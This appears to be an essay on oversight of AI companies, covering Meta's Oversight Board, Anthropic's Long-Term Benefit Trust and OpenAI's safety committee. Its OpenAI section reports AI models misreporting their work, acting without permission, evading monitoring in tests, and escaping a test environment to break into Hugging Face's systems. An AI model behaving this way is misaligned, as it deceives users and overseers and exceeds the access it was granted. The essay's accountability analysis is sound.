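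The trust protects the money the board already has but not its future income. Meta provided $130 million at the start and another $150 million in 2022. In 2024, it committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters. In May 2026, the board announced a further $13 million. Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* said this would secure the board's operations through 2028. The new sum is less than half the yearly minimum Meta committed to in 2024, although the trust may have reserves.

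Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* gives a bleaker account, based on unnamed sources. Meta had cut the board's funding significantly in 2026, signaled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members that it might stop paying after that. Staff expected more layoffs. One option was for the trust to create an organization that would do similar work for other technology companies. The trust agreement already allows this, because its stated purpose covers online platforms in general.

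Because the trust is irrevocable, Meta cannot immediately punish the board for an unwelcome ruling, but it can still let the money run out. To make its safety body more secure, an AI company could give it an endowment large enough to sustain it, or commit to a fixed level of funding that management cannot reduce.

The charter allows between 11 and 40 members. The board started with 20 in 2020 and stayed much closer to 20 than to 40 over its first five years. Members now largely choose their own successors. A committee proposes candidates, the board votes, and the trustees make the appointments. Members may serve at most nine years, so the founding members must leave by 2029.

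The board's work on AI has grown, but it mostly concerns what people post. In the second half of 2025, Meta reported the board's first decision on an AI-manipulated celebrity endorsement. In 2026, the board overturned Meta's decision on an AI-generated sexualized video, a case listed in the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. The board has also looked at AI models themselves, and its regularly updated home page, *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024), links to a report on whether large language models stifle political speech. The board has no power to make an AI developer act on that research.

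### Does the board give Meta cheap legitimacy?

Critics have argued since the beginning that Meta's Oversight Board makes the company look accountable without threatening its business. In a 2020 article for Wired, the media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan said that the board would have no influence over what defines Facebook: its global scale, its targeted advertising and its use of algorithms to promote posts. The same year, a group of academics and campaigners set up a rival "Real Facebook Oversight Board" to criticize the company from outside.

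The board is cheap for Meta, whose 2024 revenue was about $164 billion, or $30 million roughly every hour and a half. Meta also uses the board to promote itself. Turner calls the board "an industry-leading model of independent oversight" and says regulators are increasingly looking to it.

The board answered its critics in a review of its first five years, published in December 2025. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* reports that the board admitted to frustrations but said it had won more transparency, accountability and respect for human rights on Meta's platforms. The board also described its model as one that other platforms could follow, according to Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results*.

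The board has criticized Meta too often to be a mere publicity exercise. In June 2026, for example, it said the way Meta disables accounts raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). Users have also received better notices and had posts restored. But none of this disproves Vaidhyanathan's point about the board's scope. The board can be independent and right about individual posts while Meta makes its most important decisions elsewhere, as it did in January 2025.

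Meta's reported interest in ending the funding complicates the critics' argument. If the board gave the company valuable legitimacy for so little money, Meta would have a strong reason to keep paying. Meta may have decided that the board's approval is worth less than it used to be, or that the harm from its criticism now outweighs the benefit of its approval.

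## How much can outsiders check about Anthropic's trust?

Anthropic was slower than Meta to publish the rules of its safety body. It announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 but released the trust agreement only in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Until then, outsiders had to work out from summaries and state filings whether the trust could do what Anthropic described. They can now read the rules but still see very little of how the trustees use them.

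### How the trust works

The trust owns a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove most of Anthropic's directors. The share pays nothing, so the trustees don't get richer when Anthropic does. When Anthropic announced the trust, it said it expected the board to keep making the important decisions, but the trust changes whom the directors answer to. A director elected by the trust can vote to delay a profitable model without fearing removal by investors.

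Most trusts have beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", which Delaware law allows to serve a goal instead, in this case the same goal as the company's, so someone else has to enforce it. The lawyers who designed the trust wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the agreement gives this right to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company for long enough. These are also the parties whose interests the trustees may have to override. The lawyers did not mention any such right for the public.

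Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms. The designers present the short terms as a form of accountability, because trustees regularly have to satisfy their peers. But short terms also make it easy to get rid of a dissenter, because the other trustees can decline to re-elect a colleague and outsiders may never learn why. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, by contrast, can lose their seats early only for breaking a code of conduct.

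The company must also warn the trust before certain major steps. Besides the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, loops lists the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Bilanz describes the trust as able to block important decisions, but the designers and loops mention only a right to notice. Trustees who object can pressure or replace the directors they elected, which may achieve the same result as a veto but is slower and depends on finding directors who agree.

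*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's share-sale filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. They don't approve Claude's refusals or set its prices. When Anthropic announced Ben Bernanke's appointment, it described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". That check is indirect, because the trustees choose directors, the directors supervise executives, and the executives decide what to do with a model.

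### What the trustees are entitled to see

Trustees need good information to judge whether their directors are performing well. A separate agreement lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse for certain purposes, and the designers' article gives two examples, protecting confidential customer information and avoiding an effort that clearly outweighs the benefit to the trust. These two grounds are narrower than the legal, privacy and safety concerns on which Meta can refuse requests from its Oversight Board, but people who read the article in 2023 could not tell what other grounds were on the list.

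A right to ask is also of limited use to people who don't know what to ask for, as the Oversight Board discovered with cross-check. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its procedure for handling severe risks, partly addresses this problem. Under the October 2024 version, once the company had assessed a new model's dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy had to send the board and the trust any decision to proceed, along with the underlying report, before acting on that decision. The board also had to consult the trust before changing the policy.

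These provisions give the trustees a chance to object before a release, which may be the most useful thing they have after the power to elect directors. But the provisions are legally weaker, because they are in a policy that Anthropic wrote and has since revised, while the trust's right to elect directors is in the company's charter.

### From a summary to the full text

The table shows how the rules came out.

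| When | What outsiders could read |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's announcement, with the trust's purpose, its first members and the existence of an override |
| October 2023 | The designers' article, with more on information rights, enforcement and amendment |
| By February 2026 | Certificates of incorporation from 2021 to 2024, which a researcher had obtained from Delaware |
| October 26, 2026 | The trust agreement, among the exhibits to the share-sale filing |

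The first two documents described the rules without reproducing them. In 2024, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, but that nobody outside knew how many it would take. If the threshold was low, the trust could do only what stockholders tolerated. The post argued that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

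The title was deliberately tentative, and "powerless" was probably too strong. A trust that others can override still has some power, especially if overriding it takes a difficult vote and causes a public row. But the criticism of the disclosure was fair. Anthropic was citing the trust as a reason to believe that the company would put safety ahead of profit, and it had published too little for anyone to judge whether that reason was good.

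Certificates of incorporation helped somewhat, because Delaware companies must file them with the state and anyone can order a copy. Zach Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's and shared them in an online folder, which Willison (2026) found. They show, for example, that Anthropic's stated purpose in 2021 was to develop AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", and that it later changed this to humanity's long-term benefit.

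The certificates also referred to rules that outsiders could not see. According to loops, earlier versions required certain matters to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the director elected by the preferred shareholders, who are investors. The trust was originally due to elect three of five directors (60%), and the present arrangement is four of seven (57%). Either majority would have been too small to approve those matters alone. The list of matters was in a private agreement, so outsiders could not tell whether the rule covered a few financial technicalities or something as important as a model release.

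loops found no such rule in the certificate that Anthropic adopted in September 2026. Nor did it contain any way for other shareholders to override the trust. It did allow the Class T share to become an ordinary one, but only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. loops therefore inferred that the override had to be in the trust agreement, which remained private, and on October 7 called on Anthropic to publish both that and a "voting agreement" to which the trust was apparently a party. Without the second document, it was possible that the trust had promised to choose its directors in a particular way.

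Anthropic published the trust agreement 19 days later. Outside pressure may have had little to do with it, because US securities rules require a company selling shares to the public to file its charter and important contracts. loops had expected the documents to become public through such a filing. According to Anthropic's *Announcements* page, the company began presenting the offering to investors on November 10 and planned to list on the Nasdaq stock exchange that month. The filing therefore let prospective investors read the rules, which the people the trust exists to benefit had been waiting to see since 2023. They might have waited longer if Anthropic had stayed private.

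### Who can overrule the trust?

The designers described three ways to amend the trust:

1. The trustees and the stockholders agree to a change.
2. The trustees and the directors agree to one. This route closed once the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
3. A supermajority of stockholders makes the change without the trustees' consent. The supermajority needed grows as the trust's power does.

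Anthropic called the third route a "failsafe", and its reasoning was sensible. The trust was an experiment, and the company doubted it would get the design right on the first attempt. It wanted people to be able to correct a bad design but not to undo a good one whenever the trust became inconvenient. Its compromise was to raise the threshold over time, because it expected to learn from experience and expected the technology to become more dangerous.

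Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, think the override is the best part of the design. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, summarizes their argument, which starts with the example of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who would protect the brand's social mission, choose their own successors and be hard to remove. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's agreement. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their holdings in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever undid the directors' decision by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

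Fried sees the same pattern in OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman, which ended with Altman back in charge and the directors most concerned about safety gone. Fried thinks an override prevents this because trustees who know investors can remove them will back down from any plan that investors strongly oppose. They can still push the company in a certain direction, but "they can't go too far".

This may be right about how to avoid a disaster, but it makes the trust harder to judge from outside. An override that works by deterrence never has to be used. The trustees would privately consider an objection, learn that it was unwelcome and drop it, and the public would see no sign of disagreement. Fried also acknowledges that nobody has yet tested Anthropic's structure under pressure.

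The share sale changes who could do the overriding. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sets out the five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | The election of most directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
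| A | Public investors, founders and others | The remaining 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | No votes, except where the law requires them |

The founders hold more than 50.1% of the general vote because they also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Together, those shares are roughly a tenth of the company on Lichtenberg's figures, which brings the founders to about 55% of the vote. In the filing, Anthropic separates this general vote from the trust's right to choose its own directors, so the founders cannot use their majority to fill the trust's seats.

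However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Fried praised a different check, counting on investors to restrain the trustees, but Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. The new arrangement protects the trust well against investors who want faster profits, but much less against Anthropic's own leaders, since the founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei.

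A lot then depends on the employees. They hold a separate class of stock for limited purposes, and if they refused to go along with the founders, the trust would survive. The best evidence of how AI company staff behave in such a dispute is from OpenAI, where more than 90% of them demanded their chief executive's return within three days of his firing. Anthropic's employees might be more sympathetic to the trust, since many of them knew about it when they joined. But they would probably know the founders personally and the trustees hardly at all. If the trustees had never explained themselves in public, they would be in much the same position as OpenAI's directors in 2023.

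Some features make an override less likely. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, which weakens their financial motive for one. Most of them must also agree on how to vote the Class F share. Otherwise, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to end up running Anthropic when enough founders have left.

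The trust's power has also had a side effect its designers didn't mention in 2023. Because a single holder, the trust, elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules, including the one requiring an independent committee on nominations and governance. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trust was created to make the board more independent of ordinary pressures, but here it has let the company seat an executive where most listed companies could not. Outsiders know this only because the rules and committee memberships are now public.

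### Does the need for candor justify secret rules?

The evidence from the Federal Reserve gives some support to keeping the trustees' discussions confidential, and perhaps their individual votes on a director.

The need for candor does not justify keeping the trust agreement confidential, because the agreement contains nobody's half-formed opinions. A trustee might hesitate to question a director's competence if outsiders were listening, but would not hesitate because outsiders knew how many stockholders it takes to abolish the trust. If anything, secret override terms could reduce candor in public, because a trustee who wanted to criticize management openly could not point to a published rule that protected the trust from retaliation.

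Anthropic's arguments for flexibility don't justify secrecy either. Anthropic described itself as empirical, said it wanted to see how the structure worked and declined to present it as an example for others. Those are reasons to make the rules easy to change, but publishing them would not have made them harder to amend, and it would have let lawyers and researchers outside the company look for flaws. Anthropic had sought this kind of criticism in private by having legal scholars and practitioners try to find weaknesses in the design.

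There are better arguments for keeping the agreement private. Private companies rarely publish their shareholder agreements, and Anthropic may have preferred not to publicize terms it expected to renegotiate with each group of investors. It could also have worried that publishing the threshold would show a hostile coalition how many shares it needed. But the investors who might have formed such a coalition were the outsiders most likely to have seen the terms already, so secrecy would mainly have kept the threshold from people with no vote.

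The clearest harm from the secrecy was that nobody could settle whether the trust had any power. For more than two years, critics who suspected that investors could easily dissolve it argued with supporters who trusted Anthropic's assurances, over a number the company could have published in a sentence.

### A majority that lasted about a month

In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. Outsiders can check whether it has done so by counting directors, although this takes some inference, and they can check few other things about the trust for themselves.

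When Chris Liddell joined the board, Anthropic named the five existing directors and explained that stockholders and the trust elect the board between them. As loops noticed, the company did not specify which of the two had elected Liddell. loops concluded by elimination that it was the trust. On that basis, the numbers in 2026 were as follows:

| Period in 2026 | Elected by the trust | Elected by stockholders |
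|---|---|---|
| Before April 14 | 3 (Reed Hastings, Jay Kreps, Liddell) | 3 (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi) |
| From April 14, when Vas Narasimhan joined | 4 | 3 |
| From May, when Kreps resigned, until at least October 7 | 3 | 3 |

The trust therefore had a sitting majority for little more than a month before losing it again. The loss mattered because, under the certificate then in force, the chief executive could break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the three directors elected by the trust had opposed the other three over a dangerous model, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have broken the tie.

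The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat. They may have had good reasons to wait. loops presumes that Kreps left because of a conflict of interest, and it can't be easy to find someone qualified who has no such conflict and is willing to join an AI company's board just before a huge share sale. The trustees may also have been content with the board as it was. Choosing directors is their main power, so a vacancy of more than four months deserved an explanation, and they could have given one without naming any candidates.

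### From trustee to executive

The trust has also had vacancies and departures. Of its first five members, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained in October 2026. One of those who left, Paul Christiano, now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

The most awkward departure was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's. Anthropic (2026) announced on January 21 that Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had joined the trust. In August, after about seven months overseeing the company, he left the trust to become an executive at Anthropic.

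The move was public, and it may have been good for Anthropic to hire someone who understood the trust's purpose. He also gave up his seat, which avoided the much worse conflict of an executive helping to choose the directors who supervise executives. But Anthropic argues that the trustees are independent because they have no financial stake in the company. The precedent shows trustees that they could take a job there, which gives any who might want one a reason to stay on good terms with management, even if they own no shares and never make the move.

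Outsiders can't tell from the dates when he and the company began discussing the job, or whether he took part in trust business in the meantime. A published rule requiring trustees to step aside during such talks, and to wait a year or so before taking a job at Anthropic, would solve most of the problem. Whatever rules the trust had in 2026 allowed a trustee to move from the trust to the company within the year.

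Outsiders can also judge the trustees' expertise. Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the fields in which the trustees are meant to be expert. The four serving in October 2026 came from global health, national security, economics and physics, and no trustee since Christiano left has been known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint, describing the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees are accomplished, however, and a body that appoints directors may need sound judgment more than technical knowledge.

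### What the trustees have said in public

The trustees' most regular opportunity to speak is Anthropic's annual Public Benefit Report, first published in 2026. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei claims significant progress toward the company's purpose but adds that "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith" (Anthropic). The report assesses the company against five goals, listed on Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* page. The first is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". The others concern safety laws, democracy and global stability, prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits widely.

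Anthropic chose these goals and graded its own progress in about 12 pages, followed by about two pages of closing commentary from the trustees. Publishing the overseers' views in the company's own report has some value, but the report is about Anthropic's progress rather than the trust's work that year. Two pages on five such broad goals also leave the trustees little space to account for their own decisions, such as whom they appointed to the board and what they advised management to do.

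ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that experts who spoke to the Associated Press were also concerned that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, said "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The trustees are best placed to report on such a test because they can see what the company gave up and what it refused to give up.

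No disagreement between the trustees and Anthropic's management is publicly known. They may never have had a serious one, which is plausible for a company whose founders invented the trust. The trustees may have objected and got management to change its plans without anyone outside noticing. Or they may have backed down, as Fried expects trustees to do when they meet enough resistance. Publishing the trust agreement does not help outsiders tell these cases apart.

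The trustees could narrow the possibilities without repeating anything said in a meeting. Their next commentary could state how many times the company had given them advance notice of a major step, whether it had refused them any information, and whether they had formally advised against something it then did. If they had, they could withhold the details for a year or two to protect an unreleased product, and a count alone would still show whether the trust ever objects.

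## Can outsiders tell whether OpenAI's safety committee uses its veto?

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in *Musk v. Altman* on May 12, 2026, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who monitor OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the trial transcript, and Lopatto and Field reported the remark from the courtroom. The public still doesn't know which models the committee asked to delay or why. Nobody has published a similar count of the Anthropic trustees' objections.

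### From adviser to gatekeeper

The committee began in May 2024 as an advisory body led by Sam Altman and three other directors: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman (Carrier Management, 2024). After a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety procedures, the committee recommended that it become independent. From September, its members were D'Angelo and Seligman, along with Kolter, who directs Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command.

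In OpenAI's description of the new arrangement, quoted by Peters, company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. The committee would oversee launches "along with the full board" and could delay one until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns. This wording left unclear whether the committee could hold back a model that the full board, including Altman, wanted to release. A board document dated September 15, 2024 defined the committee's powers and might settle the point, but Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to publish it two years later.

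### What two attorneys general obtained

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object in return for commitments from the company. The safety committee stayed with the nonprofit. In its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI stated that the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to require safety measures, up to halting a release. Kolter likewise told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The main change was that OpenAI now owed these commitments to officials who could sue it.

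The business's directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions. Kolter has the right to observe the business's board and its committees. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that he receives whatever the directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety. These rights don't help if executives keep information from the directors too, as OpenAI's board believed Altman had done before the 2023 crisis.

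The nonprofit can also use the business's staff, research and models free of charge, and if the two disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. This would give an independent board a powerful right to information, but nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the business.

Under the memorandum, California's attorney general gets several things that the public does not:

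- the contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security, and any material amendments to it
- advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority
- access to members of the nonprofit board's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year and to senior people from the business every quarter, with "timely information" about OpenAI's operations

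The memorandum does not require OpenAI to report each time the committee delays a model, so the attorney general would have to ask. The directors who must be available for meetings come from a different committee. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", and can question the company on their behalf. But according to Not For Private Gain, nothing about the timing or content of the meetings is public, so outsiders can't check whether either attorney general's office has asked about vetoes.

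### From safety tests to the committee

A major release passes through four stages, and outsiders see less at the later ones.

| Stage | What happens | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|
| Staff tests | Safety teams test the model's abilities, behavior and safeguards | Many of the results, usually at release |
| Safety Advisory Group | Senior staff recommend approval, more testing or stronger safeguards | Sometimes the group's conclusion |
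| Management | The chief executive or a designated alternative accepts or rejects the recommendation | The release, or sometimes an announcement of a delay |
| Safety and Security Committee | Directors hear about the tests, ask questions and can delay or halt the release | Nothing routinely |

OpenAI is most open about the tests. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, includes unflattering results. For example, testers who told the model to evade OpenAI's monitoring found that it sometimes could. The overview does not mention what the advisory group recommended or whether the committee approved the release.

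OpenAI's system cards, its longer safety reports, sometimes give the advisory group's conclusion, as the April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini did. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets management reject the group's recommendations, and outsiders have no regular way of learning when it does. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable. Anyone with access to that record and the group's advice could see whether management had followed the advice.

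Even how OpenAI organizes the testing is in dispute. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided its Preparedness team's work of assessing catastrophic risks among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

The committee's own stage of the process is the least clear. An "approval right" suggests that a model needs the committee's consent, while the Preparedness Framework says the committee provides "oversight", which suggests that a release can go ahead unless the committee objects. Kolter testified that the committee had asked for more data "prior to final review", so it evidently reviews at least some models before release. The contract would show whether that review is required.

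### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. In an interview for *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the same day that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*.

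OpenAI is therefore the source for both the decision and the main reasons. The Journal reported the launch schedule and said that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. Some retellings went further. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, while Zeff describes dishonesty toward users. Readers need the test results to judge how serious the problem was.

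Neither OpenAI's public explanation nor the press reports establish who decided to withdraw the model. Management may have acted on the advisory group's recommendation, which would be the normal procedure. The committee may have demanded the withdrawal, or its questions may have persuaded management to act before a formal vote. The decision shows that somebody at OpenAI was willing to give up an imminent launch over safety, but it doesn't show that the committee was.

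The same gap appears in OpenAI's account of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, and slowed its release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company paused some training for two weeks, held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted a large one on August 28 under stricter security requirements. Throughout, OpenAI attributes these decisions to "we", without mentioning the advisory group or the committee.

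Kolter testified in May, before OpenAI announced either decision, so the two delays he described almost certainly involved other models. Outsiders therefore don't know whether the committee was involved when OpenAI held back two models in the summer and fall of 2026. They also don't know which models were involved in the two delays the committee requested.

### Three explanations for a record without vetoes

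Before Kolter testified, the committee had no publicly known vetoes. That record had at least three possible explanations:

1. OpenAI fixed problems before the committee had to act. Staff who expect hard questions may strengthen a model's safeguards in advance, or management may withdraw the model.
2. The committee deferred to management and approved whatever it received.
3. The committee did use its power, but kept this secret.

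Outsiders would see the same thing in all three cases, so the lack of a public veto gave them almost no reason to favor one explanation over another. In October 2025, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). But the committee's confidentiality rules might have kept outsiders from seeing such evidence even if it existed. The lack of a public veto also doesn't show that OpenAI's models were safe.

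Kolter's testimony supports the third explanation, since the committee had requested two delays that the public did not know about. It also gives some support to the first. He said the committee's questions and requests for data had held up a model "many other times" without a formal request to delay it.

But the testimony doesn't rule out that the committee defers to management. About 20 months had passed since the committee gained the power to delay releases, and the two delays might have lasted months or only a day. Kolter said the committee met no pushback, which could mean that management respects its judgment or that the committee asked only for what management was happy to give. He also spoke of requesting delays, and there is no publicly known case of the committee permanently stopping a model.

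Other evidence that the committee defers is circumstantial. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the business. By contrast, Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

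The nonprofit also has a financial reason to favor speed, because it will receive additional shares if the business's stock value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that this could bias the committee's decisions about releases. Part-time directors with a stake in the company's growth can still ask good questions, and none of this shows that they approved a dangerous model.

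The Hugging Face incident also raises doubts about what the committee is told. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27, but advised that stopping it "was not required". Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. If nobody did, the committee's failure to intervene reveals little about its judgment. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

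The following evidence would help distinguish the three explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI fixes problems first | Dated records of safeguards that staff added because of the committee's questions, or to prepare for its review |
| The committee defers | Approvals without questions or against the advisory group's advice, and serious incidents that it knew about but did not pursue |
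| The committee keeps its vetoes secret | A list of formal delays, with their dates and lengths |

More than one explanation can be true, since a committee might be strict about minor releases and defer on the most valuable ones. A count of vetoes means little without the number of models reviewed. Two delays in five reviews would suggest a demanding committee, but two in 50 could mean that the committee defers or that OpenAI prepares its models well. To tell deference from good preparation, someone would have to read what the committee asked and what changed as a result.

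Records of the committee's decisions are most useful if members write them at the time, before they know how a release turned out. In 2025, Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to require such records for important decisions. The committee could show the records to the attorneys general without publishing them.

### Should OpenAI publish the outcomes?

In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. There are good arguments for keeping them confidential. Disclosure could reveal trade secrets or compromise security. The committee might also hesitate to ask for a delay if every delay made the news, and staff might be more guarded when they brief it.

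Publishing a tally of vetoes could also change the committee's behavior. Members might object to a harmless model to show their independence, or avoid formal requests and settle matters by phone, as Federal Reserve officials did when they moved discussions into private talks before meetings. Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee can already delay a model informally, by asking questions that don't appear in the count of formal requests.

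These arguments justify keeping the discussions private and waiting before disclosing some delays, but not permanent secrecy about outcomes. As reported, Kolter's courtroom answer identified no model, exposed no member's opinion and gave attackers nothing to use, so he could probably have given the same kind of answer to the Associated Press. OpenAI has also publicly described GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, so naming the body that decided to shelve it would tell a competitor very little.

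Disclosure would be more awkward if the committee had overruled management, because it would make their disagreement public and might strain their relationship. But it would also be the clearest evidence that the committee is independent.

Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to explain when and how the committee has used its authority, what part it played in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face breach, and what staff and money it has. The group suggests including this in the annual public report that the business promised the attorneys general. The first report had not appeared when the group wrote in September 2026. OpenAI could also state in each system card whether the committee delayed the model and for how long. The annual report could then cover models that were never released.

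## How do closed deliberations reach the outside?

The public learned from Zico Kolter's testimony in someone else's lawsuit that OpenAI's safety committee had twice asked for a delay. Much of what outsiders know about private discussions at AI companies came out when an employee leaked a document, resigned in protest or answered a lawyer's questions. Employees can also report to regulators, and shareholders can ask to see board records, but the public sees little of what regulators and shareholders learn.

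### The arithmetic of leaks

A leak may show the public what a company most wanted to hide, as it did with Facebook's cross-check documents, but the leaker alone decides what to release and when.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people who know a secret. Suppose each person has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all n people stay quiet that year is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, for five people and 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45.5%, for thirty.

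The 2% is invented, and independence is unrealistic. Colleagues hear the same bad news, resent the same decision and take courage from one another. Suppose instead that nine years in ten are calm, with a 1% chance of each person leaking, and that a crisis in the tenth raises the chance to 11%. The average is still 2%, but the risk to the secret looks quite different:

| People who know | Independent, 2% each | Calm year, 1% each | Crisis year, 11% each | Average of calm and crisis years |
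|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 4.9% | 44.2% | 8.8% |
| 30 | 45.5% | 26.0% | 97.0% | 33.1% |

In this version, leaks are less likely overall but cluster in a crisis, when a safety body's discussions matter most. Each member of a small group is probably also more careful, because colleagues can identify a leaker among five people much more easily than among thirty. But a five-member committee's secrets are rarely known only to its members, because staff write the briefings and lawyers read them.

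Excluding overseers may do little to prevent leaks, though managers who fear leaks may be tempted to exclude them first. If each person independently has a 2% chance of leaking in a given year, leaving four overseers out of a group of thirty lowers the risk of a leak only from 45.5% to 40.9%. To justify excluding overseers to prevent leaks, management would have to believe that they are much more likely to leak than its own staff.

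### The security memo sent to OpenAI's board

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2024 interview how the company reacted when he took a concern to its directors. He said he wrote a memo in 2023 calling OpenAI's protection against theft by foreign actors "egregiously insufficient". He showed it to a few colleagues and leaders, who mostly found it helpful. After a major security incident some weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members.

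By his account, the directors then pressed management about security, and management was very unhappy that he had gone to the board. Human resources gave him a formal warning. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking a different document, a set of ideas on preparing for advanced AI that he had shared with three outside researchers. He says the company told him he was getting "a firing and not a warning" because of the security memo.

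OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson said the company appreciated his concerns and that they "did not lead to his separation", according to *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a New York Times article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The article reports that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, and that executives told staff and the board but not the public or the FBI.

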